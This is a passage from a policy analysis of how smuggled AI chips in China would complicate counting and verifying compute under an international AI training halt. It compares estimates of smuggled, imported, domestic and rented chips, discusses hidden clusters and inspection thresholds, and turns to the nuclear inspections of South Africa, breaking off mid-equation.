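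Smuggling skills are also only partly useful for hiding a working cluster. A server in a mislabelled crate has to go unnoticed for only a few days, among thousands of other crates at a port, whereas a cluster has to stay hidden for years while it uses power and employs technicians. Replica servers, false labels and accomplices who can persuade inspectors would transfer much better.

It is hard to say what would happen to demand. Ordinary companies might lose interest in chips they could not use openly, and many brokers would presumably find other work. But unmonitored chips would become the only way to do forbidden training, so a few buyers might pay a great deal for them. Of the four kinds of damage, this is probably the one governments could limit most after a halt began, provided they controlled the supply of new chips.

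### Does Beijing know where the chips are?

Even an honest government can declare only the chips it knows about. No public evidence shows that Beijing has a register of smuggled chips, but Beijing does have a good deal of partial information. C4ADS found the university purchases in Chinese government records, and China's customs service recorded billions of dollars' worth of servers arriving from Malaysia. Dealers advertise openly. The state can also already approve or refuse chip imports, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that it can do so selectively.

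Large clusters would be difficult to hide from Beijing, and there is some reason to think that most smuggled chips are in them. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the case for Plan A, the deal in the AI 2040 scenario, put about 99% of AI computing power in large data centres that their owners could declare. The remaining 1% of the world's stock was about 200,000 H100e at the end of 2025. If smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China, at least 460,000 would be in large data centres, even if every chip outside such sites worldwide was a smuggled one in China. The 99% is a rough figure for the whole world, so this is weak evidence about China. It also fits poorly with the many small sellers and buyers that journalists have found.

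Small holdings are harder to count. An official who wanted a national total would have to read thousands of procurement contracts like the universities', and a dealer's stock may not appear in any government record.

If Beijing knows where most of the chips are and wants the halt to work, officials could include the smuggled clusters in the declaration, and inspectors could visit them. The remaining damage to the count would come from chips that small holders don't report.

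If Beijing knows about a cluster and wants to hide it, it can leave the cluster out of the count and, if inspectors find it, use the history of smuggling to blame a private owner who never reported it. Inspectors would need evidence of who had known about the cluster, such as a permit, a power contract or a state-owned landlord.

If Beijing does not know about some of the smuggled chips, it will submit an incomplete declaration in good faith. Scher and colleagues separate finding the chips inside a country, which is the job of its own police and regulators, from convincing other countries that the search was thorough. An honest search would keep turning up chips for months, as small owners came forward or informants spoke up. Washington would have to decide whether each find showed that the search was working or that the first declaration had been false. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address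 this problem, since they say they do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

A government that wanted to cheat but did not know where the smuggled chips were would first have to find them by asking dealers and brokers. Each person it asked would learn something about the secret project.

### From private smuggling to state cheating

Chinese buyers have spent years evading chip controls, but this is weak evidence that the Chinese government would evade a halt. The buyers broke a foreign law that their own government considers illegitimate, either to obtain something useful or to make money. Under a halt, Beijing itself would have signed the rules, so anyone in China who hid chips would be defying their own government, which has far more power over them than the US Commerce Department does.

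The argument would also apply to the United States and Taiwan. Many of the people in the criminal cases lived and worked in one or the other, and at least two are American citizens, yet nobody concludes that either government would hide chips from inspectors.

Lohn's testimony gives another reason to distinguish private conduct from state conduct. He said that in the spring of 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate that China had not yet bought any of the chips that Washington had begun to allow. Meanwhile, smugglers were still bringing chips in. If Lohn is right that the Party prefers domestic chips, the private trade was working against official policy. Alternatively, Beijing may have liked having the smuggled chips but not wanted to be seen depending on American supply. Lohn's evidence does not settle which explanation is correct.

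Beijing could also compel disclosure. It could order owners to register their chips, punish those who did not, and shut down the open market, where dealers are easy to find. Other governments could treat this as an early test of China's intentions, since passing such a law and prosecuting a few well-connected offenders would be better evidence than anything in the smuggling cases. But Beijing could use the same power to order a cloud company with 20,000 chips not to declare them.

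Writing about Plan A on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander assumes that China would hide as many chips as it could, the whole 1.5% that analysts had failed to trace, and use them to train a dangerous military AI. He assumes the same of the United States, and Scher and colleagues likewise want each country to be able to check the other, so neither relies on the argument from habit. Scher and colleagues argue that sales records offer some protection against secret state projects, because even a classified programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Smuggled chips are the exception, so they want governments to watch the black market in case state projects are buying there.

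If the Chinese state wanted to cheat, it would therefore have a hidden stock of chips already in the country, even if it had not organised the smuggling. Some of the chips are already running in buildings whose owners are subject to Chinese law, and the state could tell a few of the largest owners to leave them out of their declarations. Buying chips from dealers would be slower but affordable. At the prices implied by the Supermicro case, with the resale markup of 1.5 to 2 times that Epoch AI reports, 100,000 H100e would cost about $2.7 billion to $3.5 billion.

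A stock of smuggled chips would have drawbacks for a government trying to cheat, since the chips may be scattered and foreign brokers know something about where they went. Scher and colleagues also expect governments to sign a halt only if concern about AI is widespread, in which case officials and engineers might be unusually willing to report a secret project. This would lower the risk but not remove it, since a government that feared a rival's AI might still want a better system of its own.

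Beijing could not be sure which chips Washington had already traced. Epoch AI notes a long gap between BIS's hold on Supermicro's shipments to the Southeast Asian company and the indictment that made the allegations public. During that time, American officials knew things about the trade that outsiders could not have known. If Beijing left smuggled clusters out of its declaration, it would risk omitting some that already appeared in a sealed American case file.

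## How much of the uncertainty comes from other sources?

Smuggled chips are a minority of the AI computing power that Chinese companies use. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk estimated the total at 2.8 million H100e, of which about 460,000 came from lawful imports, 450,000 were smuggled, 900,000 were made in China and just over a million were rented in data centres abroad. If inspectors were as unsure about the other three quantities as about the smuggled chips, smuggling would make a halt census only slightly harder.

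### Lawful imports

Lawful imports are the easiest to estimate, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales to investors. Nvidia designed several chips specifically for China, including the H20, so the number of H20s it sold is roughly the number that China bought. ChinaTalk puts that at about 1.5 million, or 224,000 H100e. Nvidia sold the older A100 worldwide, so analysts have to guess how many went to China. That guess accounts for most of the width of ChinaTalk's range for lawful imports, 395,000 to 570,000 H100e.

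The chips that Washington began to license in January 2026 should be even better documented, since the Commerce Department approves each sale and Beijing approves each import. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* describes records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips, and the department approved 880,000, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. In July, however, a Commerce official told the committee that very few had shipped.

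Later reports are hard to reconcile. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, which ended on 25 October, and has since stopped shipping them. At about $28,000 a chip, the price implied by the Hao Global case, that is about 86,000 chips. But CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, which would have cost about $17 billion at that price. Sales in earlier quarters can't explain the difference if very few chips had shipped by July. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the sales, or the two people may have been wrong.

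Even the best-documented category contains a discrepancy of about half a million H100e, which inspectors could resolve by reading the licence files and visiting the warehouses. A declaration that covered only mainland China would also leave out a stockpile outside the mainland that is nearly as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

Some of these chips may also be moving without Beijing's approval. CNA reports that small quantities of H200s have reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s was for sale there for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times its price a year earlier.

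Governments would also have to decide what counts as an AI chip. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. If each card had a tenth of an H100's computing power, the order would come to more than 300,000 H100e, all of which a census could include or exclude depending on the definition.

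### Chips made in China

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have made about 904,000 H100e of AI chips, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei's Ascend chips account for about 700,000 of that, and nine smaller makers, including Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, account for the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips in China, which probably explains why Epoch AI's total for lawful and domestic chips, about 1.2 million, is lower than ChinaTalk's 1.36 million.

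Chinese chipmakers have the best records of how many chips they produced. Some publish sales figures or are preparing to list on a stock exchange, which is why ChinaTalk trusts its estimate of domestic output more than its figures for smuggled and rented chips. But the chipmakers are also subject to Beijing's orders. If the government wanted to hide new chips, Huawei could understate its output, and no foreign seller would have records that contradicted it.

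Outsiders can still estimate output from the parts a chip needs. An Ascend chip contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and fast memory that supplies them with data. The best type, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is scarce in China, so Epoch AI adds up the memory Huawei could get from each supplier and works out how many chips it could complete. It estimates 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e, for 2026, up from 800,000 chips in 2025. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's output could reach 6% of Nvidia's, which implies at most about 1.4 million H100e.

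An estimate based on dies would be much less precise. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that if SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, devoted all its capacity to Ascend dies, it could make tens of millions a year. Estimating chip production from the memory supply works only while memory is the bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects that bottleneck to ease by 2028 as Chinese factories make more high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

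Many of the chips classed as domestic left evidence abroad. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC supplied 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Bs and about 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two dies each. ChinaTalk's estimate of 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs would need only 1.9 million dies, so TSMC could have supplied all of them with a million left over. The leftover dies are a reason to suspect the estimate is too low, although Huawei could not have used them without memory.

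Foreign suppliers' records are becoming less useful for counting China's new AI chips. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026, about 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers supplied, and the other 990,000 use Chinese memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile during the year. After that, a count based on those records would miss most new Chinese chips.

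Satellite images provide a partial check on where the chips are. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 123,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts another in the same region at 81,000. Both estimates start from the power and cooling equipment and depend on a judgement about which chips are inside. Epoch AI assumes Huawei chips at Ulanqab, where the computers can draw 221 megawatts. The same power could run enough B200s to provide at least 275,000 H100e. Inspectors who relied on the images could mistake a cluster of smuggled B200s for one of Huawei chips and undercount its computing power by more than half.

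China also publishes its own totals. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an official figure of 788 exaflops for June 2025, measured in 16-bit operations. An H100 does about a thousandth of an exaflop at that precision, so the figure is equivalent to about 790,000 H100s. The market research firm IDC projected 1,037 exaflops by the end of that year. But a reader's comment below ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the figure at 1,590 exaflops, equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if the precision is the same. That is between Epoch AI's figures of 1.2 million for lawful and domestic chips and 1.86 million with smuggled chips included. Officials may therefore have counted some smuggled chips without saying so, or may have used a broader definition of an AI chip. Inspectors could learn a good deal by asking how Beijing compiled the number.

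### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies rent computing power abroad on a large scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s, or about 37,500 H100e, through a Japanese cloud provider. It also says Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity, according to S&P Global research cited by The Korea Times.

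ChinaTalk's median estimate is 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk started from known projects and added an allowance for unreported ones. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range of 670,000 to 9 million. The lower figure comes from rentals that journalists have reported. For the upper figure, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left 16 million, and subtracting the computing power that American AI developers use left 11 million. King then lowered the figure to 9 million after looking more closely at the remaining buyers.

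The 9 million figure measures how many chips were available to rent. Chinese firms could have rented that many only if almost no one else had rented any. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate, but those reports cover only the deals that journalists found. ChinaTalk's range is therefore the better guide to current use, though use as high as King's upper bound is hard to rule out from public data.

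Rentals may also have been growing quickly. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At the price per H100e implied by the Supermicro case, that much revenue would buy 2.5 million to 3.5 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of the total rented stock. The forecast is only a rough sign of Chinese demand, because it may include data centres that mostly serve other customers and because Nvidia expects to sell the chips elsewhere.

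The operators know who their customers are, or at least who pays them, and inspectors could visit the buildings that house the chips if the host countries agreed. King knows of no provider that gives the American government a figure for Chinese use. The November rule should produce better records, but a shell company could still rent the chips in its own name.

A census of Chinese territory would miss chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and whether those chips count as China's would depend on the agreement. If they were left out, a Chinese company could comply fully at home and still train a forbidden model in Malaysia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use rented chips for large-scale training, since sending data over long distances causes delays, but the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asia.

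### Which source is the most uncertain?

The table ranks the four sources by the width of ChinaTalk's ranges. The stock includes everything acquired up to the time of the estimate. Additions during 2026 are separate and come from other estimates.

| Source | Stock, H100e | Range | Width | Added in 2026, H100e | Who has the best records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 1.2 million | Not estimated | Foreign data-centre operators |
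| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 1.15 million | 480,000 if the 2025 pace continued | No one has a full list |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 540,000 | 880,000 from Huawei | Chinese chipmakers |
| Lawful imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 175,000 | 86,000 sold in one quarter; perhaps 600,000 in Hong Kong | Nvidia, AMD and both governments |

Rented and smuggled chips are almost equal. Using Epoch AI's range for smuggling, 290,000 to 1.6 million, would put smuggled chips slightly ahead, and using King's upper bound would put rented chips far ahead of everything else.

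ChinaTalk's range for the total, 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e, is almost exactly what you get by adding up the four low ends and the four high ends separately. This exaggerates the uncertainty, because the four estimates are unlikely to all be too low or all be too high. If their errors are unrelated, the width of the total range is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared widths, or about 1.8 million. Knowing the smuggled number exactly would reduce that width to 1.3 million, so smuggling accounts for only about a quarter of it.

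A census of chips inside China would leave out rented chips, so smuggling would matter much more. The uncertainty range is about 1.3 million wide with smuggling and 570,000 wide without it. The second figure is still nearly five times the 120,000 in the earlier example of a census without smuggling. Smuggling is the largest cause of uncertainty inside China, but a census there would be difficult even without it.

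These widths reflect what outsiders do not know today. If Beijing cooperated, inspectors with access to Huawei's factories and accounts could probably narrow the domestic range considerably. No comparable accounts exist for smuggled chips, so smuggling would account for a growing share of the remaining uncertainty as the census went on.

If Beijing did not open the factories, domestic chips could soon add as much uncertainty as smuggling. ChinaTalk's range for domestic chips is about 60% as wide as its middle estimate. If Huawei's 2026 output is equally uncertain, it adds another 530,000 H100e of uncertainty. The combined domestic range would be nearly 1.1 million H100e wide if both estimates were wrong in the same direction.

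### How much of this comes from the controls?

The controls probably explain most of the uncertainty about rented chips. Renting is normal, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies. Chinese firms are unusual, though, in renting so much of it abroad. They cannot lawfully buy B200s, but until November 2026 they could rent them in Johor. Without the controls, many would presumably have put the same chips in China, where their engineers and data are. Removing the rented range would cut the width of the non-smuggling uncertainty from 1.3 million H100e to 570,000, so the controls could account for more than half of it.

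The case is weaker for domestic chips. The controls did give Huawei customers, since it overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power after official Nvidia exports paused in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* also argues that Nvidia's absence has left room for Chinese rivals. The Trump administration has made this argument for chip sales, claiming they discourage companies like Huawei from redoubling their efforts. Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, called that idea a "fantasy", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

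Events since Washington loosened the rules give Pottinger some support. Chinese companies wanted the H200, but Beijing let in only small numbers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* attributes this to Beijing's policy of encouraging technology companies to use domestic processors. Domestic production would therefore probably keep growing if the United States dropped its controls now. It is harder to say what would have happened if there had never been any controls, because Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025 gave Beijing good reason to want its own supply.

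The controls also limit China's own chip production. They restrict sales of the machines SMIC would need to make denser chips. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Without controls, China might have made more chips of its own, or it might have bought so many from Nvidia that Huawei had few customers.

The controls' effect on records is easier to see. Before Washington restricted Huawei, TSMC openly made chips for it. If that had continued, inspectors could have checked Huawei's declaration against TSMC's accounts, which would have shown roughly how many dies Huawei had received. Instead, front companies allegedly placed the orders, and the figure of 2.9 million dies is an analyst's estimate.

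## Could the hidden chips support a forbidden training run?

If a census misses some of a country's AI chips, the danger depends on how much training somebody could do with them. Developers measure a training run by the number of operations it takes, which comes from a single multiplication:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is a chip's average speed during the run as a share of its top speed, including time spent waiting. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed. The earlier example, in which 5,800 H100s completed 10^26 operations in 100 days, assumed 8-bit numbers and no waiting. With 16-bit numbers and 35% utilisation, the same run needs about 33,000 H100s.

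The table applies these assumptions to Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled chips, and to a tenth and a hundredth of it.

| H100e | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|
| 660,000 | 2 × 10^27 |
| 66,000 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 6,600 | 2 × 10^25 |

A skilled developer could probably get more out of each chip than the table assumes. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that 27 million H100e would do about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days, which implies nearly four times as much useful work per chip. Scher and colleagues assumed 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation when they estimated what past models cost to train, which implies nearly three times as much. A cheating government could also run the training for a year, which would multiply every figure by about 3.7. But smuggled clusters may run less smoothly than lawful ones, since Nvidia says it gives them no support.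 The table's figures are accurate to within a factor of a few.

### Which limits would such a run break?

Koopmanschap and Barten list the training limits in four proposed agreements. Scher and colleagues would forbid runs above 10^24 operations, and Al Ramiah and colleagues, who propose a "pause button" for AI, would set the limit at 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, both set it at 10^27. The next table shows how many chips it would take to reach each limit in 100 days. It also includes 10^26 for comparison, although none of the four proposals uses it.

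| Limit (operations) | Proposed by | H100e needed | Share of 660,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 330 | 0.05% |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3,300 | 0.5% |
| 10^26 | – | 33,000 | 5% |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 330,000 | 50% |

With a limit of 10^27, a census could miss a third of the smuggled chips and those chips would still be too few for a forbidden run of 100 days, but the census would have to find practically all the smuggled chips if the limit were 10^24.

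*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, also limits how fast a cluster may be, to 10^19 operations a second, or about 10,000 H100s. Aguirre sets the limit at 10^20, or about 100,000 H100s. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the stricter limit as soon as it was switched on, but would need nine years to complete 10^27 operations. Inspectors enforcing *A Narrow Path* would therefore be looking for clusters of 10,000 chips, and the 330,000 in the table would matter much less.

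A forbidden run would not necessarily produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues estimate that training China's DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both runs exceed their proposed limit, and anyone can download either model. In 100 days, the 1,776 chips that reached China in the Hao Global case could do about as many operations as gpt-oss-120B took. A secret run of that size would break the treaty, but with 2025's methods it would produce a model no better than those already available. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how large a run has to be before the result is dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

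The largest runs are much bigger. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. On the trend at the time, about 30 models would have passed that mark by the start of 2027. A hidden project would therefore need well over 33,000 H100e, or much more time, to get ahead of the models that existed when a halt began.

No census could enforce the limit of 10^23 operations that Scher and colleagues set on further training of a finished model. About 33 H100s could reach it in 100 days, and the 16 H100e that their treaty lets anyone keep without monitoring could reach it in seven months. Inspectors would have to rely on informants and on the treaty's restrictions on research.

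### Why the figure for all the smuggled chips overstates the danger

To do 2 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, one organisation would need every smuggled chip in China, connected and working on the same problem. No single owner is known to have more than a fraction of them.

Whether the hidden chips could support a forbidden training run depends mainly on the size of the largest single holding. If one buyer in China received all the servers in the Supermicro case, which prosecutors do not allege, it would have about 141,000 H100e and could do about 4 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. Prosecutors explicitly place about $510 million of the servers in China, or roughly 29,000 H100e. These could do about 9 × 10^25 operations in 100 days and would pass 10^26 after 115 days. Each of the 39 data centres planned in Xinjiang and Qinghai would have about 3,000 chips, enough for 9 × 10^24 operations in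 100 days.

Outsiders can't tell whether the Supermicro servers are in one building or fifty, which matters more than the total. A state that wanted a hidden cluster of 33,000 H100e could take over a company's existing cluster, if there was one. Otherwise it would have to move about 4,000 eight-chip H100 servers from scattered sites, buy the network equipment to link them, and find a building with about 33 megawatts of power. The work would need electricians, network engineers and AI researchers, any of whom might reveal the project.

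Many of the chips are also already in use, so people would notice if a government diverted them to a forbidden training run. A company that rents out smuggled B200s would have to cut off service to its customers, and a university would have to explain to its researchers where the servers had gone. A halt would make diversion somewhat easier, because the chips that developers had been using to train large models would be used much less. A government could take those without interrupting service to customers, although the developers' staff would know.

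A cluster that mixes chip types trains more slowly than its total in H100e suggests. Suppose a cluster has 100 A100s and 100 B200s, or about 280 H100e on paper. If every chip gets an equal share of the work, the B200s wait for the A100s, and the cluster runs no faster than 200 A100s, or about 60 H100e. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but this takes skill and would probably not recover all of the lost speed. A project would do better to leave out the A100s, which make up about a third of the chips in Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024.

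If inspectors and willing owners brought half of the smuggled chips into the count, about 330,000 H100e would still be missing. That would be just enough to perform 10^27 operations in 100 days if somebody could gather them all in one place. If only a tenth were gathered, the run would be about 10^26 operations, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. I think a determined government could manage a run of that size, but a dealer or an ordinary company could not.

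### How large a site could stay hidden?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers can mostly find data centres of about 10,000 H100e or more, which draw at least about 10 megawatts, if nobody is hiding them. Smaller ones are much harder to find. If the owner is hiding the site, they think that nobody can rule out facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

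The 10,000 figure is based mainly on cooling needs. A site with 10,000 H100e needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same sort of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

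Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold rests on this single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also call their range for concealed sites very uncertain. The test's four misses are too few to show where detection starts to fail.

For smuggled chips, the threshold is probably closer to 18,000 H100e, because many of them are B200s, which do more computation for the same power and heat.

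| Site, H100e | Operations in 100 days | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^25 | 9 years |
| 18,000 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 years |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 | 11 months |

Even a site that satellites could easily overlook would therefore break the limits of 10^24 and 10^25. A limit of 10^27 is much easier to enforce, because only a site near the top of the range for concealed facilities could reach it within a year. Developers can also spread training over many sites, but the largest such run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that whistleblowers and inspections would very probably expose a secret distributed run.

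### The covert project in AI 2040

In one branch of the AI Futures Project's AI 2040 scenario, China joins the deal but keeps a covert project with about 500,000 H100e of chips that a count had missed. The world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and roughly half of that goes to AI research and development. The covert project would therefore have 0.25% of the world's computing power, equal to about 0.5% of what everyone else uses for AI research.

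The branch's 500,000 H100e is about three quarters of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. So the branch is a fair guide to what China could do if it gathered most of those chips, or a smaller share of a stock that kept growing until 2029.

With 500,000 H100e, the covert project could do about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, which is above all the proposed limits. But the AI Futures Project is more concerned with whether the covert project could overtake the declared ones. The group puts the chance that it would both stay undetected and progress fast enough to win at less than 10%, because AI progress depends heavily on computing power and the covert project would have very little. Rodriguez and Cox report from an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, that he does not think a covert project using smuggled chips could keep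 up. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the group expects it would take more than a decade on hidden chips to produce an AI that could rapidly improve itself.

That leaves little margin, because the plan would delay superintelligence only until 2040, about 11 years after the scenario's deal begins. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the 2040 date. If the covert project needed ten years instead of, say, fifteen, it could finish before the delay ended. In the scenario, better ways of checking, including reliable lie detectors, would have ruled out a covert project by then. Those tools do not exist yet, and the estimate that a covert project would need more than a decade depends on a model of AI progress that nobody can test.

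One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that if the deal slowed American developers, China would gain something from signing it and cheating, whether or not its covert project succeeded. This is a good reason not to treat the 10% as the chance that China would try. But the deal would also slow China's declared developers, and China would risk losing the whole agreement if the project were discovered.

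A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers would probably discover an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware would be enough, so controls on large data centres would not help much. Others replied that the plan does try to slow such discoveries, and that most improvements in algorithms need a lot of computing power to find or to use. The commenter wanted officials from each country to work in the other's laboratories and keep new methods secret. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know about an efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret. The covert project's chances depend more on how likely such an algorithm is than on the exact number of hidden chips, and this exchange did not settle how likely it is.

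Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites AI 2040's estimate that the agreement has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If it collapsed, China would no longer have to hide its covert project and could share the results with its declared developers. In AI 2040, those results would probably be of little use, because the declared projects resume training in 2030 and would have moved ahead of the covert one.

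A covert project would gain a much larger advantage during a long halt. The AI 2040 estimate of less than 10% assumes that supervised developers keep improving their models with nearly all of the world's chips. Scher and colleagues propose stopping frontier training for decades if necessary, so developers who complied would stop improving their models. In a year, 500,000 H100e could do about 5 × 10^27 operations, about 50 times the 10^26 that Grok-3 passed. A covert project with that much compute might well overtake everyone who had kept the agreement, so the AI 2040 estimate is too low for a halt of that kind.

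### Old chips and better algorithms

A hidden stock of chips matters less as the world makes more of them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of an earlier scenario by the same group, projected that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027. The table starts from about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and extends that growth rate one year past the forecast. The last row uses the 2034 figure that Hamamoto reports from AI 2040.

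| End of year | World stock, H100e | 660,000 H100e as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 3.3% |
| 2026 | 45 million | 1.5% |
| 2027 | 100 million | 0.7% |
| 2028 | 230 million | 0.3% |
| 2034 (AI 2040) | 60 billion | 0.001% |

The 60 billion figure is an assumption from a scenario of explosive economic growth, and the real number could be far lower. The shares also depend on the assumption that smuggling stopped in 2025. If another 480,000 H100e arrived every year, the hidden stock would be about 2.1 million by the end of 2028, or 0.9% of the world's total. Its share would still have fallen by more than two thirds in three years.

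But the same chips can do more as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues note that the capability of models trained with a given number of operations rises quickly, so a run at their limit would produce a better model in 2030 than in 2025. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in 2028. The cluster needed to reach it in 100 days would shrink from 33,000 H100e to about 4,000, falling below Koopmanschap and Barten's 10,000 in less than two years.

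Whether the hidden chips become more or less dangerous over time depends on what people fear. Their shrinking share is reassuring if the worry is that a rival will get ahead, provided the declared chips can still do frontier training. It hardly matters if the worry is that somebody will build a model above some fixed level of capability, because the same old chips can train more capable models every year. A halt exists mainly to prevent anyone from building such a model, so a government should not take much comfort from the age of the hidden chips.

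Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that negotiators would have to lower the compute limit over time. Lowering it would weaken one of their more encouraging findings, that inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once if they control all new ones. A search that ruled out sites above 10,000 H100e in the first year would not have ruled out the 4,000 H100e sites that mattered three years later. Inspectors would also have many more places to search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

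Governments could slow this down by restricting research. Scher and colleagues would ban some work on AI algorithms, while AI 2040 would have developers improve their models mainly by using more chips, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how much such restrictions would achieve. Alexander expects that dangerous training will eventually need only the kind of hardware a university has, and that no agreement could then work without trust, since anyone might be hiding a few small supercomputers. He thinks that is a few decades away at most, and by then the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 would be a small part of the problem.

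## What happened when inspectors counted what a state had hidden?

No government has yet had to declare smuggled AI chips, so the nearest evidence comes from the weapons inspections of the 1990s. South Africa, North Korea and Iraq had each hidden a weapons programme, and inspectors had to work out how much each had made and whether any was left. The IAEA, which worked in all three countries, largely settled the South African account within two years but never verified North Korea's first declaration. The dispute over Iraq lasted 12 years, until an invasion ended it.

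### South Africa

South Africa secretly completed six nuclear devices between 1979 and 1989 and had the core ready for a seventh. The devices used highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20% U-235, the isotope that makes a bomb possible. In February 1990 the country's president ordered officials to take the devices apart. By 6 September 1991 they had melted down the HEU and returned it to the state corporation that had produced it. The agreement that let in IAEA inspectors took effect ten days later.

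South Africa's first declaration, in October 1991, listed its uranium and nuclear plants but did not mention its bombs. Inspectors spent most of the next year checking the list without knowing what the uranium had been for. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence that the declaration was incomplete. The inspectors had also visited a site in the Kalahari desert where South Africa had once prepared to test a bomb. They described a corrugated-metal building on a concrete floor and found no sign of nuclear testing. South Africa had abandoned the site in 1977, apparently without a test, so the finding was literally correct, but the inspectors did not mention the site's two test shafts.

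The president told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993. Officials had finished destroying most of the secret documents the day before.

The declared inventory held up all the same, because the HEU from the bombs was already in it. To establish that, inspectors had to work out how much the enrichment plants had made over their whole lives. An enrichment plant splits the U-235 in its feed between a small amount of enriched product and a much larger amount of depleted uranium, so:

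U-235 in the feed = U-235 in the product + U-235 in the depleted uranium

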